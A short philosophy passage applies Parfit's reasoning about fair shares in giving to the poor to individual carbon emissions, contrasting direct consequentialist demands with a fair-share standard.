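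People's views of their fair share would also matter. Parfit discusses how much rich people should give to the poor, and his point carries over to emissions. A direct consequentialist who knows that others will give little has to give away almost everything. Someone who gives the amount that would be best if every rich person gave it might give only a quarter or a half of their income. Similarly, a traveller with a strong sense of justice might cut their emissions by as much as everyone ought to, and feel no duty to make up for those who do nothing. That is less than a direct utilitarian would ask, but far more than most people do now.
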